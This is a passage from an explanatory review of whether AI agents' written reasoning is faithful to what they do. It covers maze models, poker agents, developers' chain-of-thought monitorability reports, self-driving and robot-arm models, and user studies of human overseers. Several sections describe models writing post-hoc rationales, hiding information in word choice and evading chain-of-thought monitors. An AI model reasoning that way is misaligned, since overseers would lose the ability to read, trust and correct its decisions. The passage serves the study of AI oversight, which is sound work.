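Reinforcement learning made the Searchformer-style model far more successful but roughly halved the share of its correct routes that had valid traces. An overseer who looked only at the routes would have seen a large improvement and no sign that the traces had become less valid. On Wilson mazes, validity stayed at about 98%, so reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce validity, but it didn't reliably improve it either.

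Trace length was also an unreliable sign of a problem's difficulty. For the Wilson model, the rank correlation between the two was 0.98 on familiar mazes but 0.02 on Searchformer-style mazes, which the model had not trained on. An overseer who took a long trace as evidence of careful work could therefore be misled when the model faces a new kind of problem.

### Invalid traces and causal dependence

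The experiment doesn't establish that the models ignore their traces, because nobody edited a trace while a model was working and checked whether the route changed. A trace can be invalid because of one badly formatted entry and still lead to the right route. Formatting errors were the most common first mistake among models with matching traces. Even an irrelevant trace could affect the route, because the model reads the trace as it writes the route.

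A valid trace also doesn't show that the model used it to find the route, since the model might work out the route directly from the maze and write a correct search alongside it.

The swapped traces are evidence about coverage, because a search through a different maze cannot, in its ordinary meaning, contain the reason for choosing a route through this one. It is as if the delivery robot compared two routes through a different hospital and then correctly took the lift to the lab. The models with matching traces also provide some evidence against dependence. In about 7% to 8% of their responses, the trace broke no rules but led to a different route from the one the model gave, so the model did not simply copy its answer from its search.

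A better test would be to edit a trace so that it leads to another legal route, then let the model continue. If the model gives the new route, the trace controls the answer. The test would need mazes with loops, because a Wilson maze has only one route that doesn't double back.

### From small models to large ones

These transformers have about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, and they only solve mazes. The researchers deliberately trained some of them on irrelevant traces. The experiment shows that a model can write reasoning that is orderly and useful but irrelevant, though it does not measure how often large commercial models do so.

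Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a much larger model that had already learned from ordinary text. They trained it on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with traces written in structured English. It solved 100% of new Wilson mazes after training on matching traces, 98.0% after swapped traces and 99.7% after routes alone. They consider this largely consistent with their earlier results, since the model solved only 1.3% before this training. But swapped traces were no better than no traces, so the most striking earlier finding did not recur. They suggest that Qwen may already have been able to solve mazes and only needed to learn the answer format.

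With matching traces, all of Qwen's correct routes through Wilson mazes had valid traces, but only 33.7% of its correct routes through unfamiliar, cave-like mazes did. The drop in validity under new conditions therefore carries over to a larger model, at least in this task. However, Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models explain their own classifications more faithfully, so results from small models may understate how faithful large models' explanations are.

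Valmeekam and colleagues accept that a model's intermediate text can be meaningful, but argue that it doesn't have to be. They recommend that people in safety-critical work check the final answer independently instead of relying on that text. This works well for a maze, where software can quickly test the route. It is harder when an agent decides whether to delete a file or email a customer, because there may be no program to check the decision.

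### Following a stated rule in poker

A model can also write sound reasoning and then reach a conclusion that doesn't follow from it. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, looked for this in simulated games of Texas Hold'em poker. Wang asked separately whether the agent carries out the decision it states and whether that decision follows from the reasons it gives.

The agents almost always carried out their stated decisions. When they had to write the decision on a separate labelled line, it conflicted with the action 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A cruder program that inferred the decision from phrases in the text gave conflict rates of 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini. Most of these conflicts were measurement errors, because an agent often mentions several possible moves before choosing one,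 and the program picked out the wrong one.

For the second question, Wang had the agents write down two numbers. *Equity* is roughly the chance of winning the hand. *Pot odds* measure the price of staying in:

pot odds = amount to call / (pot + amount to call)

If the pot is 50 chips and a player must pay 10 to continue, the pot odds are 10/60 = 0.167. The agents also restated a rule to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call.

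In one poker hand, Haiku wrote an equity of 0.42, pot odds of 0.167 and the correct rule. The rule required a raise because 0.42 is above the threshold of 0.217. Haiku called instead, and wrote that its hand had only "marginal strength". Such contradictions occurred in 11.3% of Haiku's fully labelled decisions and 3.1% of DeepSeek's. In 99.5% of Haiku's contradictions the action was too cautious, so they weren't random. In a separate comparison, telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut its contradiction rate from 13.9% to 6.8%.

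The near-perfect match between decision and action shows adherence to a one-step plan, but it doesn't establish why the agent chose its move. The contradictions are failures of coverage, because something besides the numbers and the rule influenced the decision. In the example, the extra sentence about marginal strength may well be the missing reason. Calling may even have been good poker, since Wang's rule is a simplification.

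Even if a decision follows from the rule, the written equity could be an unfaithful explanation of it, because the model might choose a move first and then write an equity that justifies it. An experimenter could test this by changing the written equity before the model continues and checking whether the decision changes.

Software can catch the contradictions by applying the stated rule to the stated numbers. If the delivery robot wrote "lift 9 minutes, corridor 10, take the faster route, decision: corridor", a one-line program could stop the robot and alert the overseer. This check doesn't require the true travel times, but the agent must write its reasons in a fixed format.

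### General tests of written reasoning

A language model's *chain of thought* is the text it writes before its answer or action. Well before the maze and poker studies, researchers were testing whether this text is faithful. As Wang recounts, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that irrelevant features of a question could sway a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, reworded it or inserted mistakes, and checked how the answer changed.

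Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, match tests like these to three ways in which written reasoning can be unfaithful:

- The model settles on an answer and then writes reasons for it. A researcher can test this by planting a cue that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.
- The model needs to write in order to compute, but the words don't describe the computation. A researcher can test this by removing or altering parts of the text.
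- The model hides information in its choice of words. A researcher can test this by rewording the text without changing its apparent meaning, and checking whether the model does worse.

No single test detects all three problems. The maze models with swapped traces seem to have the second one, which a careless version of the second test could miss. If deleting the trace made such a model fail, a researcher might conclude that the trace was faithful, when it would only show that the model needed to write something. To test the content, the researcher needs to make a change with a predictable effect, such as editing the trace so that it leads to a different route.

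*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness may not improve its results on others. It also describes newer tests that compare a model's written reasoning with its internal features and circuits.

The main evidence on current models comes from their developers. Davies and Bearman reviewed what three companies had published by mid-October 2026. Much of it is about *monitorability*, which is how well a person or program can detect bad behaviour by reading the chain of thought. Monitorability is related to faithfulness but not identical to it.

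OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported a substantial decrease in monitorability. It found the model's reasoning less faithful in some scenarios than an earlier model's. GPT-6 Astra can also complete many more tasks without written reasoning, and is much better than its predecessors at controlling what it writes when told to. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning as harder to monitor than that of its past models, but still readable and informative. Anthropic still finds some unfaithful reasoning in its tests, but less in its more powerful models.

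These results are mixed, and they are hard to compare because each company uses its own tests. None of the three companies publishes results for the full set of faithfulness tests that Davies and Bearman recommend. Still, the findings for GPT-6 Astra show that better models don't necessarily produce more informative reasoning.

### Tasks that require the text

A good reply to much of this scepticism is that a language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next word. If a task needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The text must then contain real information, and a model that tried to hide its reasoning would struggle to finish the task. Davies and Bearman cite Emmons and colleagues, who found that models have difficulty evading monitors when a task requires a chain of thought.

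OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra fit this argument. In its safety overview, OpenAI reports that the model could evade monitoring, mostly in tests that instructed it to do so. But the company found no evidence of reasoning hidden in seemingly unrelated text, and concluded that the risk "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks". So an overseer has more reason to trust the written reasoning when a plan is long and difficult.

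The swapped traces show a limit of this argument, though. The small maze models did far better when they learned to write a trace, even though the trace contained nothing relevant to an ordinary reader. So even if a model needs to write a trace, people may not be able to understand it. The comparison isn't perfect, because the models without traces were trained differently and were not the same models with their traces removed.

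The argument also applies to fewer tasks as models improve. Davies and Bearman note that research models can already reason in internal numbers instead of words, although no company has confirmed using such a design in a leading model. Press reports suggest that GPT-6 Astra repeats some of its internal computation, which would let it reason more without writing, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this.

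Many decisions that matter to an overseer are easy. A modern language model can compare 9 minutes with 10 without writing anything, so the delivery robot may not need its written comparison to choose a route. An engineer could make the text necessary by having one model write a forecast for each route and a second model choose a route after reading only those forecasts. Roy and colleagues used the same principle when they erased their duck-finding agent's memory and left it only the message. An existing bias towards one route could still skew the first model's forecasts, so the overseer would also need to compare them with how the trips turn out.

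## Written reasoning in robots and self-driving cars

Some robots and self-driving cars write out their reasoning before they move. A car might write "slow down because a cyclist is ahead" and then plan its path for the next few seconds. An overseer can read that sentence and soon check whether the car slows down. But the network that plans the path usually receives the camera images as well as the sentence, so it may plan from the images alone.

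### From a sentence to a movement

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, trained a robot arm with a typical reasoning vision-language-action model. Given an instruction such as "put the soup and the butter in the basket", it works like this:

1. The network receives the instruction, the camera images and its latest written plan. It then produces a marker for either thinking or acting.
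2. After a thinking marker, it writes down all the steps of the task, the steps it has completed and the next step, such as "pick up the soup".
3. After an acting marker, another part of the network turns random noise into arm commands by denoising, much as some robots generate video.
4. The arm carries out the commands until the network produces another thinking marker.

The network learned from recorded demonstrations, which the language model Gemini had divided into steps and labelled. Training reduced a weighted sum:

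loss = 0.5 × (text error) + 0.5 × (action error)

The text error measures the difference between the network's plan and the labelled plan. The action error measures the difference between the network's commands and the demonstrated ones when the network is given the images, the instruction and the labelled plan. Neither error measures whether the commands carry out the plan the network wrote.

In the demonstrations, the plan and the movement always match, so the network can learn to move correctly either by following the plan or by reacting to the images and the instruction, and both reduce the training loss equally. Suppose the delivery robot learned from trips on which people took the lift whenever they saw trolleys in the corridor. It could learn to write "the corridor is blocked, so take the lift" when it sees trolleys, and separately learn to drive to the lift when it sees them.

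Wu and colleagues found that their robot arm's written plans were always correct in one test on familiar tasks, and that most failures came from the arm's movements. For example, after writing that it would pick up the soup, the arm could grasp the cream cheese instead.

### Driving without the reasoning

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested whether a driving model needs its reasoning. They built a dataset, DriveMind, from about 50,000 moments of real driving. For each one, GPT-4.1 received the scene and the path the human driver went on to take, and wrote an explanation of that path. The training text therefore consisted of post-hoc rationales, and a model that imitates it perfectly learns to write such rationales before acting instead of afterwards.

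They then trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with different inputs and outputs, and let each one drive in a simulator. These are the results for paths three seconds long:

| Version | Driving score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, all inputs | 92.4 | 2.2% |
| No reasoning | 92.6 | 2.6% |
| No reasoning, no cameras | 92.5 | 2.5% |
| Reasoning, no record of past movement | 87.9 | 5.1% |
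| Reasoning, no past movement or current vehicle state | 81.3 | 5.3% |
| Reasoning, no past movement, vehicle state or navigation | 79.2 | 6.6% |

Removing the reasoning barely changed performance, while removing the vehicle-state and navigation inputs reduced it a lot. The drop was even larger when Song and colleagues compared the planned paths with those of human drivers, with the score falling from 92.6 to 54.6.

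These versions were trained separately, so the one without reasoning may simply have learned another way to drive. Song and colleagues therefore also let the version with reasoning write out its reasoning, then replaced the driving decision at the end with an incompatible one from another scene before it planned a path. Its score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2. If the car had followed the wrong decisions, the score should have dropped much further.

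These scores have a serious limitation, since a car without cameras did as well as one with them. Over three seconds, a car's path depends mostly on its current speed and direction, so reasoning can do little to improve the scores. Reasoning might still help at a junction where the right choice depends on a traffic light.

Another experiment is harder to dismiss. Song and colleagues mirrored the car's recent sideways movement in the input, so that a drift to the left appeared as a drift to the right. The car's planned turn also switched sides, but its written reasoning still supported the original turn. They found this contradiction in every sample they inspected from a version given extra reinforcement learning. An overseer reading the explanation would have expected the car to turn in the opposite direction from the one it planned.

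### Reasons that contradict the scene

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, inserted entire explanations instead of a single decision. They used one scene, in which a car accelerates straight through a green light, and tested two driving models and two general-purpose models. For each model, they replaced its reasoning with five alternatives:

- A pedestrian is approaching the crossing, so be careful.
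- The light has turned red, so brake immediately.
- Accelerate through the junction.
- Turn left.
- Turn right.

A model that followed its reasoning should have produced five clearly different paths. The researchers also hid the camera images, the record of recent movement, or both, to see when the text began to matter. They judged the spread of the paths in words, not distances:

| Inputs besides the reasoning | OpenREAD (driving) | Alpamayo 1.5 (driving) | General-purpose models |
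|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and recent movement | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Cameras only | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Recent movement only | some effect | no effect | meaningless paths |
| Neither | good effect | no effect | meaningless paths |

OpenREAD followed written reasoning only without a view of the road. Similarly, the duck-finding agent used its message only after researchers had reset its memory. For Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA, the written reasoning made no visible difference under any condition.

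A car may be right to ignore some of these explanations. If the cameras show a green light and the text describes a red one, the cameras are the better evidence. The experiment therefore tests whether text can override the images, not whether it helps when the images leave the choice open. Alpamayo's results are harder to explain this way, because it also ignored the text when both its other inputs were hidden. But that situation is far outside its training conditions, and one scene is very little evidence.

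Chembu and colleagues also gave 13 models a much larger test, with 7,285 questions about causes in driving scenes and 1,000 paths to predict after an imagined change, such as a light turning red. Models that answered more questions correctly did not predict normal driving paths any better (the correlation was about −0.1). This is little evidence of whether any single model follows its reasoning, since a model can reason badly and follow its reasoning or reason well and ignore it. The responses to imagined changes are more informative. Orion kept essentially the same path in 98.7% of cases. Alpamayo 1.5 clearly changed its path in the right direction in 16.8% of cases, and WiseAD, the best model, did so in 48.7%.

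### Simulating several movements and keeping one that fits

Wu and colleagues try to correct mismatches between a robot arm's written steps and its movements while the robot is running. After the network writes the next step, it generates ten candidate movements. Software simulates each one up to the point where the network would next pause to reason. GPT-4o then compares the final simulated image with the image from the start of the task and judges whether the movement has achieved the written step. The arm carries out the first candidate that passes.

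This raised success most when conditions were unfamiliar. With a new background and camera position, the arm succeeded in 45% of trials, over 17 percentage points more than the next-best method. On new combinations of familiar tasks, checking ten candidates instead of using one raised success by 15 points. On familiar tasks, the arm succeeded in 94–97% of trials.

The check also gives the text some control over the movement. If an experimenter changed "pick up the soup" to "pick up the butter", GPT-4o should reject the candidates that lift the soup. The choice also depends on the simulated outcome, as it does when a robot chooses among several imagined videos. But GPT-4o can only choose from the candidates the network generates, so if all ten reach for the soup, changing the text won't produce one that reaches for the butter.

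GPT-4o judges only whether the arm achieves the step, not why the step was a good idea or what happens on the way. A movement that knocked over a glass beaker might pass if the soup ended up in the gripper. All the experiments were also run in simulation, where the software could predict outcomes by running copies of the same simulator. For a real robot, Wu and colleagues suggest using a learned world model or a detailed digital copy of the scene. Any errors in those predictions, such as the parcels that slip in reality but not in a generated video, would then affect the check.

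### Training the movement to match the words

Checking ten candidates takes time, so *From Reasoning to Action* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) moves the checking into training. Its system, CoRAct, writes its reasoning in a form that software can measure. The text specifies how the gripper should move, rotate, and open or close, and gives a *waypoint*, the position in the camera image where the gripper should end up.

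The network first learns to write this text, generate movements and predict the image that follows a movement. The image predictor doesn't receive the text, so it can't simply draw the gripper at the stated waypoint. The researchers then freeze the network and train a small addition that chooses the noise from which each movement starts. For every example, it generates eight movements and scores each one:

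reward = −(movement error) + λ × exp(−d/τ)

The movement error measures how far the commands depart from the text. Here d is the distance between the stated waypoint and the gripper's position in the predicted image, and λ and τ set how much it matters. Training makes the better-scoring starting points more likely. When the robot runs, it needs only one sample.

| Measure | Before matching | After matching |
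|---|---|---|
| Position error | 0.401 cm | 0.171 cm |
| Rotation error | 0.534° | 0.420° |
| Gripper agreement | 69.8% | 91.8% |
| Waypoint error | 5.998 pixels | 0.542 pixels |

Success improved less than agreement did. It rose from 47.5% to 51.8% on VLABench, a set of manipulation tasks that require some general knowledge, and from 73.5% to 75.5% on RoboCasa's kitchen tasks. The waypoint measure uses the predicted image rather than the real one, so it only shows that the text agrees with the model's forecast. The gripper could still miss the waypoint in reality.

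This is strong evidence that the robot follows its written plan over short movements. But the text is closer to instructions than to a reason. An overseer who reads that the gripper will move three centimetres left and close can predict the movement well, but doesn't learn why the robot chose that object.

Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to testing whether the robot's written text causally affects its movements. When the robot wrote incorrect movement text, a separate language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, corrected it, and the robot continued from the correction. On a flower-arranging task, this raised success from 24% to 52% without the matching training and from 26% to 66% with it. On a task with chemistry tubes, success rose from 22% to 40% without the training and from 30% to 52% with it. The text must have influenced the movements even without the matching training,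 and the training seems to have strengthened that influence. But the experiment covered only two tasks, and success rates don't show whether each movement changed as the correction specified.

### Rewarding reasoning that fits together

A car's explanation usually contains more than a movement instruction. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, divide it into a description of the scene, a justification and a decision. They trained a critic called Pinocchio to check five links:

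- Does the description match the camera images?
- Does the justification fit the description?
- Does the decision fit the justification?
- Does the planned path carry out the decision?
- Does the planned path also fit the justification?

If a car writes "the lane is clear, so keep going, decision: yield" and then yields, it would pass a check that compares only the last step of its text with its action. Pinocchio should still reject the link between the justification and the decision.

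The critic gives each link a probability c of being consistent. During reinforcement learning, the car's reward combines these probabilities with the accuracy of its path, along with a small requirement to use the right format:

reward = −(path error) + Σ log c

If all five links have a probability of 0.9, the sum of their logarithms is −0.53. If one link drops to 0.1, the sum falls to −2.72, so the car can't easily make up for one bad link with four good ones.

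Foutter and colleagues trained the car on driving in the United States and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. All five links were consistent in 61.4% of its responses. The figure was 43.4% for a car rewarded only for accurate paths and 57.5% for a car whose reasoning another model had compared with expert reasoning. The first car's average path error was about 4% larger than that of the car rewarded only for accurate paths.

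Gemini graded these responses and had also labelled the examples Pinocchio learned from. The car may therefore have learned to match some of Gemini's grading tendencies as well as to reason better. Gemini's grades are still informative, because it agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87–95% of the links in a small sample.

The researchers also used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The car trained with Pinocchio recognised the hazard and responded for the right reason in 7.6% of them (about five scenes), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. The researchers call this a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only about two scenes.

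A less prominent result is more relevant to faithfulness. The path of the car trained with Pinocchio responded appropriately to the hazard in 31.8% of scenes, but its reasoning did so in only 18.2%. So in at least some scenes, the car seems to have responded to a hazard that its reasoning didn't properly take into account. A few of these responses may be coincidences, since the car might have been going to slow down anyway, but we would expect them if information can pass from the cameras to the path without going through the text.

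### One cause behind both

Foutter and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They define faithfulness strictly: the text must carry all the information that determines the action. If an experimenter overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, and information from the camera images must not be able to bypass the text and restore the original path. They show that a car meeting this standard would pass all five of their checks, provided the checks were perfect. But a car can also pass every check while computing its path in a way that bypasses the text.

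The delivery robot would be such a case if seeing the trolleys caused it to write its sentence and, separately, to go to the lift. The sentence would be true, the decision would follow from it and the robot would do what it wrote. But if an overseer changed the sentence to "someone is about to move the trolleys, so take the corridor", the robot would still enter the lift.

Better agreement between text and movement can't rule this out. Training that rewards agreement may even achieve it by changing the explanation to suit the movement. CoRAct avoids this in its matching stage by keeping the text fixed and training only the movement, but training with Pinocchio's reward can change both.

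Chembu and colleagues suspect that rewarding a model for consistency between its reasoning and its path can damage its reasoning. Alpamayo, which was trained with this kind of reward, scored 33.7 points lower on their causal questions than the general-purpose model they compare it with. OpenREAD, whose training graded its answers separately from its driving, lost only 2.3 points. The hypothesis rests on three models that differ in many other ways, and nobody has retrained one of them with a different reward to test it.

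As long as the trolleys reliably cause both the sentence and the trip to the lift, the sentence is a good predictor of what the robot will do. It is less reliable in unfamiliar conditions, where the sentence may appear without the trip or the trip without the sentence, and the overseer can't use it to correct the robot.

The strict standard may also be too demanding for a robot that has to move. "Turn right" doesn't specify how far away the kerb is, so a good driver must keep looking at the road while turning. It is more reasonable to require that the text control the choice it is supposed to explain, while the images control the details. Under either standard, the evidence has to come from changing the text and observing whether the robot moves differently.

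### Erasing the plan

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, made this kind of change to a robot whose plans consist of numbers instead of sentences. Each step of the plan gives a target position for the arm, a gripper setting and a duration. The researchers erased the target by replacing it with the arm's current position, and kept the images, the instruction and the random noise the same. They measured

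sensitivity = (change in movement after the edit) / (change in movement from new random noise)

In the original design, the sensitivity was 0.6%, so erasing the target affected the arm far less than ordinary randomness did, and it didn't lower the arm's success rate. An overseer who saw the targets on a screen would have seen a plan that the arm barely used. The planned duration had more influence, with a sensitivity of 19% when the researchers added four time steps.

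The obvious fix was to feed the target into every layer of the network. This raised sensitivity to 348%, but the arm succeeded in only 15% of trials. It had learned to follow the planned displacement and largely ignore the camera images, so it no longer corrected its own errors.

Xie and colleagues fixed this with three changes. They limited the extra connection to the early stages of denoising, when the network settles the rough direction of the movement. During training, they also added noise to the target, and sometimes removed it, so that the network still had to use the images. With these changes, sensitivity was 42.6%, and success on long tasks rose from 91.0% to 96.2%. Erasing the targets now lowered success by 7.4 points, to 88.8%.

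The plan therefore influences the arm after the repair, but in most trials the arm could still complete the task without the planned positions. The edit may simply disrupt the arm, as with reversing the frames of an imagined video, so replacing the target with another reasonable position would be a better test. Xie and colleagues also trained each version only once, so some of the difference in success may be due to chance.

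### Correcting the reasoning as it is written

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, change sentences instead of numbers. They ask whether software can correct a robot's reasoning, and whether the correction then changes what the robot does. Their method, TRUST, uses a separate model that reads the reasoning as it appears, compares it with the camera images and estimates the chance that the finished text will be correct. If that chance is too low, TRUST adjusts the choice among the ten likeliest next words (or parts of words):

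new weight = old probability × exp(β × (score − average score))

The score is the estimated log-odds that the text will end up correct if it continues with that word, and β sets the strength of the correction. In the driving tests β was 15, so if one word scored 0.2 higher than another, the correction multiplied the ratio of their probabilities by about 20. The rest of the driving model stays the same, so any systematic change in its behaviour must come through the text.

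With Alpamayo 1.5, TRUST raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0%, as judged by another AI model. Karnik and colleagues then ran 888 simulated drives. Among the 300 where the uncorrected car had strayed furthest from the human driver's route, the share with a collision fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. The car also wrote more than twice as many statements about braking, and the total slowing that followed them nearly tripled.

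These results are good evidence of causal dependence, but better reasoning did not improve the driving everywhere. Across all 888 drives, collisions fell only from 144 to 136, which is within chance variation, and in the 588 easier drives they rose from 98 to 104. Some of the other 300 drives probably went badly by chance, so choosing them by how badly the uncorrected car did favours any method tested on them afterwards. This selection effect is unlikely to explain the whole drop in collisions on those drives, because picking the best of four uncorrected explanations left the rate at 15.3%.

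The findings seem to conflict with those of Chembu and colleagues, who saw no effect of text on the same model. The most likely explanation is that the two studies changed the text in different ways. Chembu and colleagues inserted reasons that often contradicted a simple scene. TRUST mostly replaced mistakes with statements that matched what the cameras showed, and its benefits appeared in difficult drives. In one example, Alpamayo was about to turn left on a yellow arrow because its reasoning referred to the green light for traffic going straight. When the researchers substituted reasoning about the arrow, the car slowed to a stop. Both signals were in view, so the text may have determined which one the car acted on. Effects too small to see in a single plotted path could also add up over a whole drive.

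Karnik and colleagues got a very different result with DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm. TRUST raised the accuracy of its statements about whether it was holding an object from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the accuracy of its stated next actions from 68.8% to 85.9%. Yet its success rate over 1,509 trials hardly changed, from 78.9% to 78.3%. Without correction, when the arm wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved accordingly in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and didn't noticeably move in the rest. (Some of those cases may be harmless, for example if the arm was still approaching the object.)

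They also replaced the arm's reasoning directly, in the same 100 trials each time:

| Reasoning given to the arm | Success |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% |
| Its own, with the stated action reversed | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

These differences are all within chance variation. The text had some effect, because gripper commands differed from the original in about 19–27% of the altered steps, but the changes bore no clear relation to the text's meaning. A test that measured only whether the movement changed would have shown that the movement depended causally on the text, but not that the text's meaning had little influence. If an overseer corrected this arm's false statement that it was holding a pot, the arm would probably do no better at picking up the pot.

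## What human overseers learn from being shown rollouts

Editing a robot's plan can show that the plan drives its movements, but not that a person who watches the plan will understand the robot any better. To find that out, researchers have to test people. Their studies measure four outcomes:

- whether people can predict what the agent will do
- whether they can work out why it failed
- whether they approve or stop it at the right times
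- whether they trust it or feel satisfied with the explanation

Only the first three show that an overseer has learned something. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people checking a programming agent's work, makes a similar distinction. It defines *perceived oversight* as how carefully and successfully people think they checked the work, and *effective oversight* as whether they found and dealt with a defect the researchers had planted.

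Few of the studies used rollouts that the agent had used to choose its actions. Most showed recordings, simulations run afterwards or lists of planned steps. The studies are therefore better evidence on whether seeing a possible future helps than on whether it matters that the agent computed that future itself.

### Predicting what the agent will do

The clearest exception involves AlphaZero, whose search compares many lines of play before each chess move. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, used these lines to teach four grandmasters. They first had software look for ideas that separate the lines AlphaZero chose from the lines it rejected. Let z be the network's internal numbers for a position. The software looks for a list of numbers v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that at every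 step t

v · z(chosen line, t) ≥ v · z(rejected line, t)

The researchers kept only ideas that another network could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. They then picked chess positions that illustrated each idea.

The grandmasters first chose a move in each position, then saw AlphaZero's preferred line for the same positions, and finally tried new positions based on the same ideas. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. Each player had only 12 to 16 positions per stage, and their combined total rose from 13 right answers out of 52 to 24. An answer was right if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the players had become better at predicting the agent.

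There was no control group, so some of the gain may come from practice or from easier positions in the last stage. The rejected lines served mainly to find the ideas, but AlphaZero's analysis of one position also covered the move the grandmaster had preferred. After reading it, the grandmaster could explain how that move would have given Black a good reply. This kind of explanation answers a contrastive question, although few overseers know their field as well as a grandmaster knows chess.

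Recordings of real behaviour can also make people worse at prediction. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, trained an agent to reach a goal in a four-room grid, always starting from the same room. It did well from there but usually failed from the room used in the test. Online participants watched ten videos of the agent, then saw it start in the test room and chose which of three continuations was really its own. There were ten people in each group:

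- Those who had seen randomly chosen videos from the training room were right 4% of the time.
- Those who had seen the moments when the agent was surest of its action were right 15% of the time.
- Those who had seen the agent continue from many different places were right 36% of the time.

Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. One of the wrong answers showed an agent that always reached the goal, and people who had watched ten successes probably chose it. People who watched the varied videos avoided this mistake but learned little more. In a second task, participants predicted only whether the agent would succeed, and the three groups did about equally well (63%, 64% and 69%).

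In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) studied agents that drove on a simulated motorway and gave different weights to speed, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. At selected moments, the software made the agent take its second-best action and then follow its usual policy for a few steps. Some participants saw the result alongside what the agent actually did. Others saw bars that divided the Q-values of the agent's actions among the three rewards. All participants then judged which of two rewards an agent weighted more heavily.

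In the first study, 115 people each saw one kind of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw all three kinds. People rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7:

| Explanation | Correct, study 1 | Satisfaction, study 1 | Correct, study 2 | Satisfaction, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips of the agent only | 31% | 5.40 | not tested | not tested |
| Alternative outcomes | 42% | 4.90 | 40% | 5.16 |
| Reward bars | 45% | 5.06 | 48% | 5.06 |
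| Outcomes and bars | 64% | 5.29 | 63% | 5.04 |

The combination clearly led to the best understanding in both studies, but satisfaction hardly varied, and the group that understood least gave the highest average rating. When the second group ranked the three explanations, 57% put the alternative outcomes first and 53% put the combination last, so a designer who relied on user ratings would have dropped the most informative display.

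The software simulated the alternative outcomes after the agents had chosen, so the agents did not use those outcomes to decide. The bars reflect the decision more closely, since they break down the values the agent uses to rank its actions. People seem to have needed to see both the consequences of each option and the value the agent gave it. The delivery robot's overseer would likewise need to see both the trolleys and the comparison of 9 minutes with 10.

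### Working out why the agent failed

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, tried a different kind of picture. Instead of showing what would happen next, they showed what the world would have had to look like for the agent to act as the user wanted. They used a Dreamer agent, which learns a world model in training, and added a *reverse world model*. The two models predict in opposite directions:

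- forward: p(next state | current state, action)
- reverse: p(current state | next state, action)

The researchers trained the reverse model on the agent's recorded experience played backwards. When a user names a preferred action, the forward model predicts the state that would follow, and the reverse model then generates a state that could have come before it. The user sees this earlier state as an image.

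The researchers trained agents to make coffee in a game world, then changed the world so that the agents failed, for example by moving or blocking an essential object. Seventy people watched videos of four failures and saw four snapshots from each. For 37 of the participants, each snapshot came with a generated image of the world the agent would have needed to succeed. Participants then picked an object and a description of what had happened to it. Only one of the 16 possible combinations was correct.

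People with the generated images were right 64.9% of the time, and people without them 26.5%. The gap was largest when an object had moved (86% against 33%). Both groups did poorly when the missing object was not essential (27% against 3%). The groups took about the same time, and those with the images reported a lower workload. They also reported more trust in the agent, even though it had failed in all four videos, which illustrates why trust is a poor measure of what people have learned.

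The improvement in diagnosis is large, but it may not depend on the agent's own expectations. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained each agent in an unchanging world, so an image of what the agent needed closely resembled a picture of that world before anyone tampered with it. An ordinary screenshot of the original kitchen might have helped just as much. The study can't rule this out because the comparison group received no explanation.

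The method may also depend on the reverse model's limited experience. If the user's preferred action would lead from the real kitchen to a certain next state, then the real kitchen is a correct prediction of what came before that state. A reverse model that had seen many altered kitchens might return the real one, and the user would learn nothing. The image also fails the test of causal dependence, because the policy doesn't use the reverse model when it acts. Researchers could still check the image by putting the agent in the imagined state and seeing whether it takes the preferred action.

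Longer sequences seem to be harder to use. *ACTER* (2024) describes explanations that show how a different series of earlier actions would have avoided a failure. In a user study, these explanations did not help non-experts diagnose or correct failures. Participants had to connect a chain of states and actions to the outcome, whereas those in Singh and colleagues' study only had to spot a difference between two images.

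A test on a real car shows what a planned path can leave out. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) studied a planner that generates 146 possible paths and follows the one with the highest score. The researchers added CW-Net, which computes each score from the probabilities of a few labelled concepts, such as "close to cyclist", so the concepts determine which path the planner follows. A dashboard showed the driver the planned path and the concept probabilities.

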